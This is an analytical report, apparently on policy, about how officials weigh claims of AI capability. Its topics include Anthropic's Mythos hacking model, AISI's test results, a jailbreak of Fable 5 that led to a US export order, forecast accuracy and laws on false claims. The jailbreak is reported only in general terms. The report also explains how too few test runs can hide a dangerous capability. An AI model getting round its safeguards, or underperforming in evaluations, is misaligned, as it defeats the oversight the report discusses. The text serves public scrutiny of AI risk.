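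Readers had to take most of this on trust, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some claims hard to verify, and partly compensated by publishing hashes of the hidden reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing one letter of the document changes the code. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had already written it in April. Until then, readers can't check whether the report is correct.

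The figure of "thousands" was also partly an estimate. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The company then estimated the number of severe flaws by assuming that rate held for the rest. It may not, because Anthropic sent the flaws it considered most serious to the reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

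Officials heard similar warnings in private. Fortune (2026) cited a report that Anthropic had told top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks more likely. The company also briefed the federal standards institute and CISA, the agency that helps to protect American banks and power plants from hackers, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefed senior officials at the White House. The White House could ask the NSA's hackers for a second opinion. But two weeks after the launch, CISA still had no access to the model, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and so could not test the company's description of it.

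Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Anthropic was engaging in "fear-based marketing". Altman was not a neutral critic, since OpenAI was briefing federal officials about its own hacking model that month. But Anthropic did benefit from the attention. The administration had banned federal agencies from working with the company, but after Amodei's visit President Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up".

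### What the British test found

AISI published the first detailed outside test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation, which included industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the office part of the network.

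These networks were easier targets than many real ones. AISI gave the model access to the networks at the start, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended companies.

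The lack of defenders matters especially for a model that succeeds three times in ten. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 30% chance if the first failure alerts a security team that shuts the attacker out. The measured success rate also comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

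In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos had apparently gained new capabilities since its launch. But according to Epoch AI's June review, this newer version was the one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. AISI's first test therefore probably used a weaker version and understated the capabilities of the one those partners had.

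In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

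### Why practitioners were calmer than policymakers

By early May, governments in several countries had met banks to discuss the risks, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Many security specialists thought this response was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers" in Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, published on 20 May. He called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought nothing known about its use in the field justified the response.

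They mainly argued that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. A researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years. Organisations struggle to confirm which flaws are real, decide which matter most, and fix them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, added that most threats still involve no AI and ransomware gangs can already complete an attack in under an hour.

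The same article also contains evidence that supports the warnings. The researcher with early access said that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models did, with less detailed instructions, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use. Nine days earlier, Google had announced the first known case of a major crime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale.

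A quiet first month was weak evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, because only about 50 selected organisations were supposed to have the model and the company's warning was about what would happen when similar abilities spread. Practitioners had a stronger case when they disputed that Mythos would immediately let criminals do things they could not do before, a claim more common among officials than in Anthropic's own documents. Still, the company had used alarming language with people who could not judge it, and Reuters observed that the reaction raised Anthropic's stature along with the perceived threat.

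Other specialists supported a strong response. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat Mythos as a national security risk that needed urgent action, while noting that models had shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025. In June the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). Those agencies can see secret evidence, but they may also have been relying on the same company briefings and tests as everyone else, a problem similar to the one the Gaither panel's many experts had in 1957.

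### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated two abilities that most of the public argument had conflated. To assess how well Mythos Preview exploits flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), so the earlier trend would have reached its level in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

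The index uses some scores that Anthropic and OpenAI measured themselves, and one of the tests that raised Mythos Preview's score the most was Anthropic's own. But AISI's simulations and two newer public benchmarks also raised it substantially. According to Epoch AI, some critics had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for the weaker early version, or at benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

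The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear because no suitable benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, partly because of Anthropic's $100 million. The May total was 3.6 times the baseline, so if spending had risen fivefold, the organisations would have found about 28% fewer flaws per dollar than before, even with the new model.

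Individual cases point both ways. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos Preview's help, and compared the model to an elite security engineer. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 flaws to Mozilla that it found with Opus 4.6, but the two numbers cannot be compared without knowing how much effort went into each search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools. It also raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

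The best evidence that Mythos Preview is better than older models at finding software flaws comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and two older models one run each at about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. The older models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of lower severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while neither older model took full control of any. The comparison controls for the number of runs but not their cost, and it mixes finding flaws with exploiting them. An outside tester could settle the question by giving an old model and a new one the same budget to search the same code.

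### How a test became a breach

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Rudd's own words are not public. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release, and the remark helped his case.

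The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* quoted the sentence accurately within days, but did not mention that it described a test. Social media users then turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". The government had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Nobody had broken in from outside, and the NSA had confirmed nothing. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

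News sites altered the claim too. Warner had said "our" classified systems, which could mean the whole government's, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* referred only to the NSA's. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* made the dramatic claim in its headline and noted further down that no government agency had publicly confirmed it.

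On 23 June an unnamed US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours in tests that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran together, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

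This is only a partial denial, since the model might have exploited the flaws later. It also comes from a single unnamed person, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, and the NSA declined to comment. Outsiders can't tell whether Rudd overstated the result, Warner misunderstood it, or the official played it down. To decide, they would need to know how many systems the testers tried, what access the model had at the start, whether anyone was defending the systems, and how long human experts take to do the same job. The government could probably publish some of this information without naming the systems.

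### The June export directive

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5, the same model with safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. On the evening of 12 June, the government sent the company a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

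No public evidence shows that Senator Warner's remark about the classified-systems test caused the order, though some coverage treated the test as an explanation because the order came a day after he spoke. Warner had learned of the test from Rudd, so officials already knew about it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes another trigger. On the night of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had jailbroken the new model, meaning that it had got round the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The test may have made officials more nervous about a jailbreak.

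David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Amodei had refused the government's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. It also said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. The government had not published its order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders could not check its reasons.

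Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The company had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to withdraw the order. Their letter described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's claims in April. Many signatories wanted their access back, so they had a reason to play down the danger. According to The Economist, the order also locked out AISI, just when an independent test would have been most useful.

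The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the order did not deny foreigners any dangerous capability described in that report. Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them.

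Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The withdrawal could mean that Anthropic had fixed a real danger, or that officials wanted to back down without embarrassment. In August Warner and four other senators asked the administration for its standards and legal authority. In their letter, published by Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they did not repeat the remark about classified systems.

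Anthropic's emphasis changed with its situation. In April it stressed how unusual Mythos was, but in June it described the leaked abilities as ordinary. The two positions are compatible, because the June one was about what a single technique had extracted from a model with safeguards. Still, an official who had heard only the April briefing could reasonably have expected any jailbreak to be a disaster.

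### Claim by claim

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting flaws (Anthropic) | Supported | AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index agree |
| It had found thousands of severe flaws (Anthropic) | Uncheckable in April, plausible since | Partners' fixes and the jump in recorded flaws fit the claim |
| It was a leap in finding flaws (Anthropic) | Not yet supported | Spending rose at the same time |
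| People without training could get working exploits (Anthropic) | Uncheckable | The company gave examples but no failure rate |
| Similar abilities would soon spread (Anthropic) | Supported | China's GLM-5.3 followed in just over four months |
| Mythos "broke into almost all" classified systems (Warner) | Uncheckable | The results are secret, and an official confirmed only that it found flaws |
| The NSA confirmed a breach (social media) | False | It was an authorised test, and the agency confirmed nothing |
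| The Fable 5 jailbreak was a threat to national security (US government) | Unsupported in public | Anthropic reproduced the findings with weaker models |

The table omits Anthropic's most frightening statement, that the fallout "could be severe", because almost nothing could prove it wrong. The statement has no date, probability or measure of severity, so a year without a major attack would not refute it. Even if a bad attack did happen, that alone would not establish that Mythos-like models were to blame. Anthropic could have given officials a probability that, within a year of such models becoming freely available, one would help shut down a hospital network or a power company. Officials could then have compared that forecast with the NSA's, and later with what happened.

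## Are governments also told too little about what AI can do?

Many AI forecasts from 2022 to 2025 can now be checked, and most of those about mathematics, software and hacking were too low. Many of the forecasts came from researchers and experienced forecasters with no product to sell.

That record is the best argument that understatement is the larger error. Officials who distrust the labs turn to independent experts, and those experts were further off than the labs. Some of the errors were decades long, which matters because a government may need years to replace its encryption or pass a law. The labs also keep their best models private, so even an accurate account of the public models understates what AI can do.

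### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict risks to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, who have proven records of predicting world events. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But respondents underestimated AI progress, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that the superforecasters were the furthest off. A government that asks its best generalist forecasters about AI may therefore get less accurate answers than they usually give.

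Later forecasts did little better. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The table adds forecasts from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon, from the independent evaluator METR, is the length of task (in the time it takes a person) that a model completes 80% of the time.

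| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 (median) | 60% chance that AI solves one, or substantially helps, by 2040 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Todd, from August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
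| Todd, from August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | Three-hour time horizon at the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 | Very fast progress throughout 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |

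The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million award. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The expert panel had put the chance of such a result by 2027 at 10%, and Todd at 7%. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's investments are a good reason to check his advice, but anyone who ignored it because of them would have missed a useful warning.

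On hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute twice found within about six months that its estimate of the growth rate was too slow.

Part of the error came from projecting linear growth. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 10% after another 18 months. If the score keeps doubling, it reaches 32%. Todd admits making this mistake. It was also unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

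The heads of AI companies erred in the other direction. Of the five prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by August 2026, four had proved too optimistic, including Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The sample is small, and the site deliberately collects the loudest claims. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. Even an error that small could leave a commander who planned an operation around the six-month date waiting up to a year longer for a working system.

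Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so has a position to defend, although the article lists forecasts that Todd got wrong. A bigger limitation is that most of these forecasts concern tasks with checkable answers. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

### The forecasters who moved their dates

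The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the project's forecasts in August.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months before, the earliest forecast among them was Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of it arriving before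 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. The scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

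Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's figure of 1.9 could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from an 8% speed-up to a 152% one. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. Anthropic supplied the data while it was planning to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a lab whose AI speeds up its own research. The forecasters also have an interest in the result, since they want companies to pause or slow development. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

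Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

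Officials do not have to settle this dispute before they act, because even Erdil's 20% estimate is far higher than the probability of most disasters governments prepare for.

### Motives for playing AI down

A company that faces a new rule or a lawsuit has reason to describe its model as ordinary. Anthropic described its model this way in June 2026, when it wanted the government to lift an export directive, although Anthropic's tests of weaker models supported the description.

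A company can also understate a model's abilities without lying, by testing it only a few times. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 3% of attempts. A company that tries ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no successes, and can then truthfully report that the model failed every time. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a law imposes costly duties on the developer of any model that can do the task, the company has little reason to test more.

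Officials who promote rapid adoption have to argue that AI is powerful enough to be worth buying and safe enough to buy quickly. They may therefore accept a lab's claims about a model's usefulness but dismiss the lab's warnings about its danger, even when both are based on the same performance.

Experts have reputations to protect. A scholar who has argued for years that current methods can't reason loses standing when a model proves a theorem, and may respond by redefining reasoning. Someone who has predicted superintelligence for years faces the same temptation when explaining why it hasn't arrived. In both cases, the shift is easier to spot if the original prediction included a date.

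### The "doom loop"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on social media that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by 2030. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and warned that superhuman systems able to "hack anything" would soon exist. The main post had more than 150 million views within days.

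At a defence conference on 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI. He described a "doom loop" in which people move from predicting mass unemployment to predicting human extinction, and then to fearing data centres and change in general, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and work with government could reduce the harms. But three months earlier, he had called the weaponisation of AI models concerning and said companies had a responsibility to protect their models, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

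Michael had led the Pentagon's push to adopt AI quickly and helped lead its failed negotiations with Anthropic, which was suing the department. This gave him a reason to dismiss the warning, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. In his reported remarks, he gave no evidence about what the models can do, and he named ways to manage the risk without saying why they would work in time.

Coxon had less to gain than most people who warn about AI. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon had worked at the two labs for about three years in total, and left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months short of receiving any equity. Coxon told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that staff hold the belief Coxon described, and put the chance of AI killing all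 humans within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's AI testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk.

This support shows that many insiders are sincerely afraid. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues at a few companies share data, friends and assumptions, and Hubinger's 10% is a judgement rather than a test result. But Michael could have asked for the internal results that worry them, and his department was able to test at least the claim about hacking.

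### A reassurance that outsiders can't check

The cryptography statement of 5 December shows how hard it is to judge a reassuring claim. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had found were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also said the findings did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. But they gave no exact dates for the discoveries. They also named no affected algorithm, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out.

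CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (2026) treated the labs' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, sounded far more concerned after a private briefing. In posts quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he wrote "Do not underestimate it" and told readers to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the internet. British officials, like the labs, saw "no immediate threat", but outsiders don't know whether those officials tested the findings or relied on what the labs had told the US government.

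The reassurance depends heavily on the word "immediate". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and the NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If an embassy sends a message today that must stay secret for 15 years, and an attack becomes practical in three, a spy who stored the message will be able to read it 12 years too early. The damage became unavoidable once the message was sent and stored, even though the threat was not yet immediate.

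The labs' actions are more informative than the wording of their statement. Both moved the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. Such a change takes money and engineers' time, which suggests that they take the problem very seriously. The labs also had a reason to sound calm, because they argued in the same statement against slowing legitimate cryptography research, but an honest lab would have withheld the same details.

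### How both errors can happen at once

Progress in AI models can be faster than officials have heard, even when the product in front of them is worse than the seller says. Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and they did not. In 2026 his company announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Researchers can set a new model to work on a theorem the day they finish training it, but a ministry's product may contain a model from the previous year, lack access to the ministry's files, and still need a person to check each answer. Earlier assessments of military technology were also wrong in both directions. American estimates of Soviet missiles were too high in one decade and too low in the next, and GPS proved indispensable even though it arrived late.

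An official can't correct both errors by applying the same scepticism to every claim. Suppose an official halves every claim. A contractor says its tool resolves 80% of cases, and the official assumes 40%, which turns out to be right. A lab then warns that within 12 months models will be able to break into a widely used type of server. The official halves the expected speed of progress and plans for 24 months, but models can do it after nine, 15 months before the defences are ready. The official needs separate records of how well products have worked and how accurate forecasts have been.

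### What each error costs

| Decision | If officials believe too much | If officials believe too little |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Money and time lost, and lives too if the system fails in combat | Staff work without a useful tool, or with equipment that new attacks make unsafe |
| Defending | Some repairs come earlier than necessary | Rivals steal secrets or disrupt services before the repairs are finished |
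| Regulating | Rules burden useful products and can lock out defenders | Harm occurs before any rule applies |

For defence, underestimating AI is usually a worse error than overestimating it. Suppose replacing an agency's encryption early costs an extra $1 billion, and a successful attack before the replacement would cost $20 billion. Early replacement is worth the money if the chance of such an attack is above 5%. An official who thinks the labs are probably exaggerating, and puts the chance at 10%, should still replace the encryption early. Even if the forecast is wrong, the new encryption also protects against quantum computers.

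When a government buys a system that chooses targets, overestimating it is generally worse than underestimating it, since a failure can kill people and the government can still buy the better model next year. Delay can also lead to deaths if the system works, so a small trial is better than a refusal. Long-lasting equipment is an exception. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. If a government buys radios meant to last 20 years and dismisses claims about AI code-breaking, it could end up replacing all of them.

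Regulators face the most uncertain choice, because laws are slow to pass and slow to repeal. The June export directive showed the harm in acting on an alarm that the government had not supported in public, since it cut off Britain's testers along with everyone else. Waiting is also risky, because a bill introduced in January 2027 would apply only from mid-2029 if it took 18 months to pass and another year to come into force. That would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right, and about 11 years before full automation if Erdil's median is right. A law whose duties begin only when a model passes a specified test would suit either forecast better, but it would reward labs for testing lightly unless somebody else ran the test.

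## What happens to those who make false claims, and to those who report limits?

American law punishes false statements of fact much more readily than inflated forecasts, and many overstatements about AI are forecasts. The law also does little for a company that loses a sale because it admitted a weakness in its product.

### What each law covers

| Law | What it punishes | Main penalty | What it misses |
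|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Knowingly false claims for federal money | Three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim | Hype that never leads to a payment |
| Truth in Negotiations Act | Inaccurate cost and price data | A price reduction | Whether the product works |
| Securities law | Misleading investors | Fines, repayment, and prison for criminal fraud | Private statements to officials that never reach investors |
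| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive marketing | An order to stop | Usually cannot fine a first offender |
| California's SB 53 | Misleading statements by frontier labs about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Claims about how useful a model is |

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. It covers companies that recklessly ignore the truth as well as those that lie, so an executive can't avoid liability by refusing to read a bad test report. If a company lies to win a contract, every later invoice under that contract can count as a false claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

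Secrecy can defeat such a suit. In 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer dismissed by the contractor TRW, sued the company, alleging that it had faked results from software meant to tell enemy warheads from decoys. TRW denied it, and a team advising the Pentagon defended the software. In 2003 a judge dismissed the case because the government said a trial would expose state secrets, so her allegations were never tried.

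The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government knows about a problem and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the problem didn't matter. A programme manager who knows that a demonstration was staged, but pays to keep the programme from being cancelled, gives the contractor a defence.

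Under a separate criminal law, lying to a federal agency about something important can bring up to five years in prison, even when the speaker isn't under oath. The law covers only some statements to Congress.

The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 concerns prices. It requires some contractors to certify that their cost data are accurate, complete and current, but a contractor could comply fully and still sell a target finder that doesn't work. Congress has also narrowed the act's reach by raising the contract value above which it applies. Toh and Gledhill report that this threshold rose from $100,000 originally to $2 million by October 2025. The 2026 defence act raised it to $10 million for contracts awarded after June 2026. Between 2017 and 2019, the parts supplier TransDigm arranged for 95% of its military contracts to fall below the threshold in force at the time.

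Many large AI contracts exceed $10 million, but the act exempts "commercial" products because competition is supposed to keep their prices fair. The Pentagon has put Palantir's Maven licences in that category. Toh and Gledhill object that the public can't buy a version of Maven built to handle classified data, so officials have few prices to compare it with.

Regulators have been more active against AI washing, which means misleading investors or customers about a firm's use of AI or what its AI can do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI made purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand. Investigators in these cases could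 check whether the AI existed, which is easier than proving that a real model is less reliable than its seller suggests.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv, settled in November 2024, is closer to a dispute about performance. Evolv sold AI-assisted scanners to schools, and the commission said the company had falsely claimed that they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless objects. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv paid no fine, but agreed to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing, not the effectiveness of its technology. The right to cancel may help a buyer with a poor product more than a fine would, because the fine would go to the Treasury.

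SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only one of these laws written for frontier labs. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The wording seems to cover exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. A lab that oversold a targeting model to the Pentagon would probably not violate SB 53.

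### Why forecasts and opinions are hard to punish

Suppose an executive tells a general, "I believe the next version will identify launchers reliably by June." If it doesn't, the executive was wrong but did not necessarily lie. A prosecutor would need evidence of what the executive believed at the time, such as an email from the company's engineers that gave a date two years after that June.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court set out the main ways an opinion given to investors can be unlawful. The speaker may not hold the opinion, it may contain a false fact, or it may mislead by leaving something out. For example, a court can check the accuracy figure in "We believe our tested accuracy of 95% is the best in the industry." Courts usually treat statements with almost no factual content, such as "We believe our model will transform warfare," as advertising that no sensible buyer relies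 on.

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995, after companies complained that shareholders sued whenever a prediction failed. Investors generally can't win a private suit over a public company's forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection doesn't apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public.

This leniency has a good reason behind it, because many forecasts about AI from 2022 to 2025 were too low, and if courts punished every failed prediction, labs would have a strong reason to tell governments nothing about what they expected. But the rules also encourage companies to be vague, since giving a specific figure carries more legal risk than claiming that AI will be revolutionary.

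A written contract can spare the buyer from having to prove that anyone lied. If a seller promises that its system will find 90% of launchers in an agreed test, and it falls short, the buyer can claim for breach of contract. Army officials gave up much of that advantage with the Microsoft headset because they never decided what level of acceptance by soldiers would count as success.

### How large must a penalty be?

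Suppose that overstating a system raises a company's chance of winning a contract from 20% to 35%, and that the contract would bring $40 million in profit. The overstatement raises the company's expected profit by 15% of $40 million, or $6 million. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $60 million to make honesty more profitable.

That calculation assumes the company can be caught whether or not it wins. A losing bidder sends no invoices and delivers no product, so few people would check its claims. If only a winner can be caught, the chance of punishment falls to 10% of 35%, or 3.5%, and the penalty must exceed $171 million.

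| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed if any bidder can be caught | Penalty needed if only a winner can be caught |
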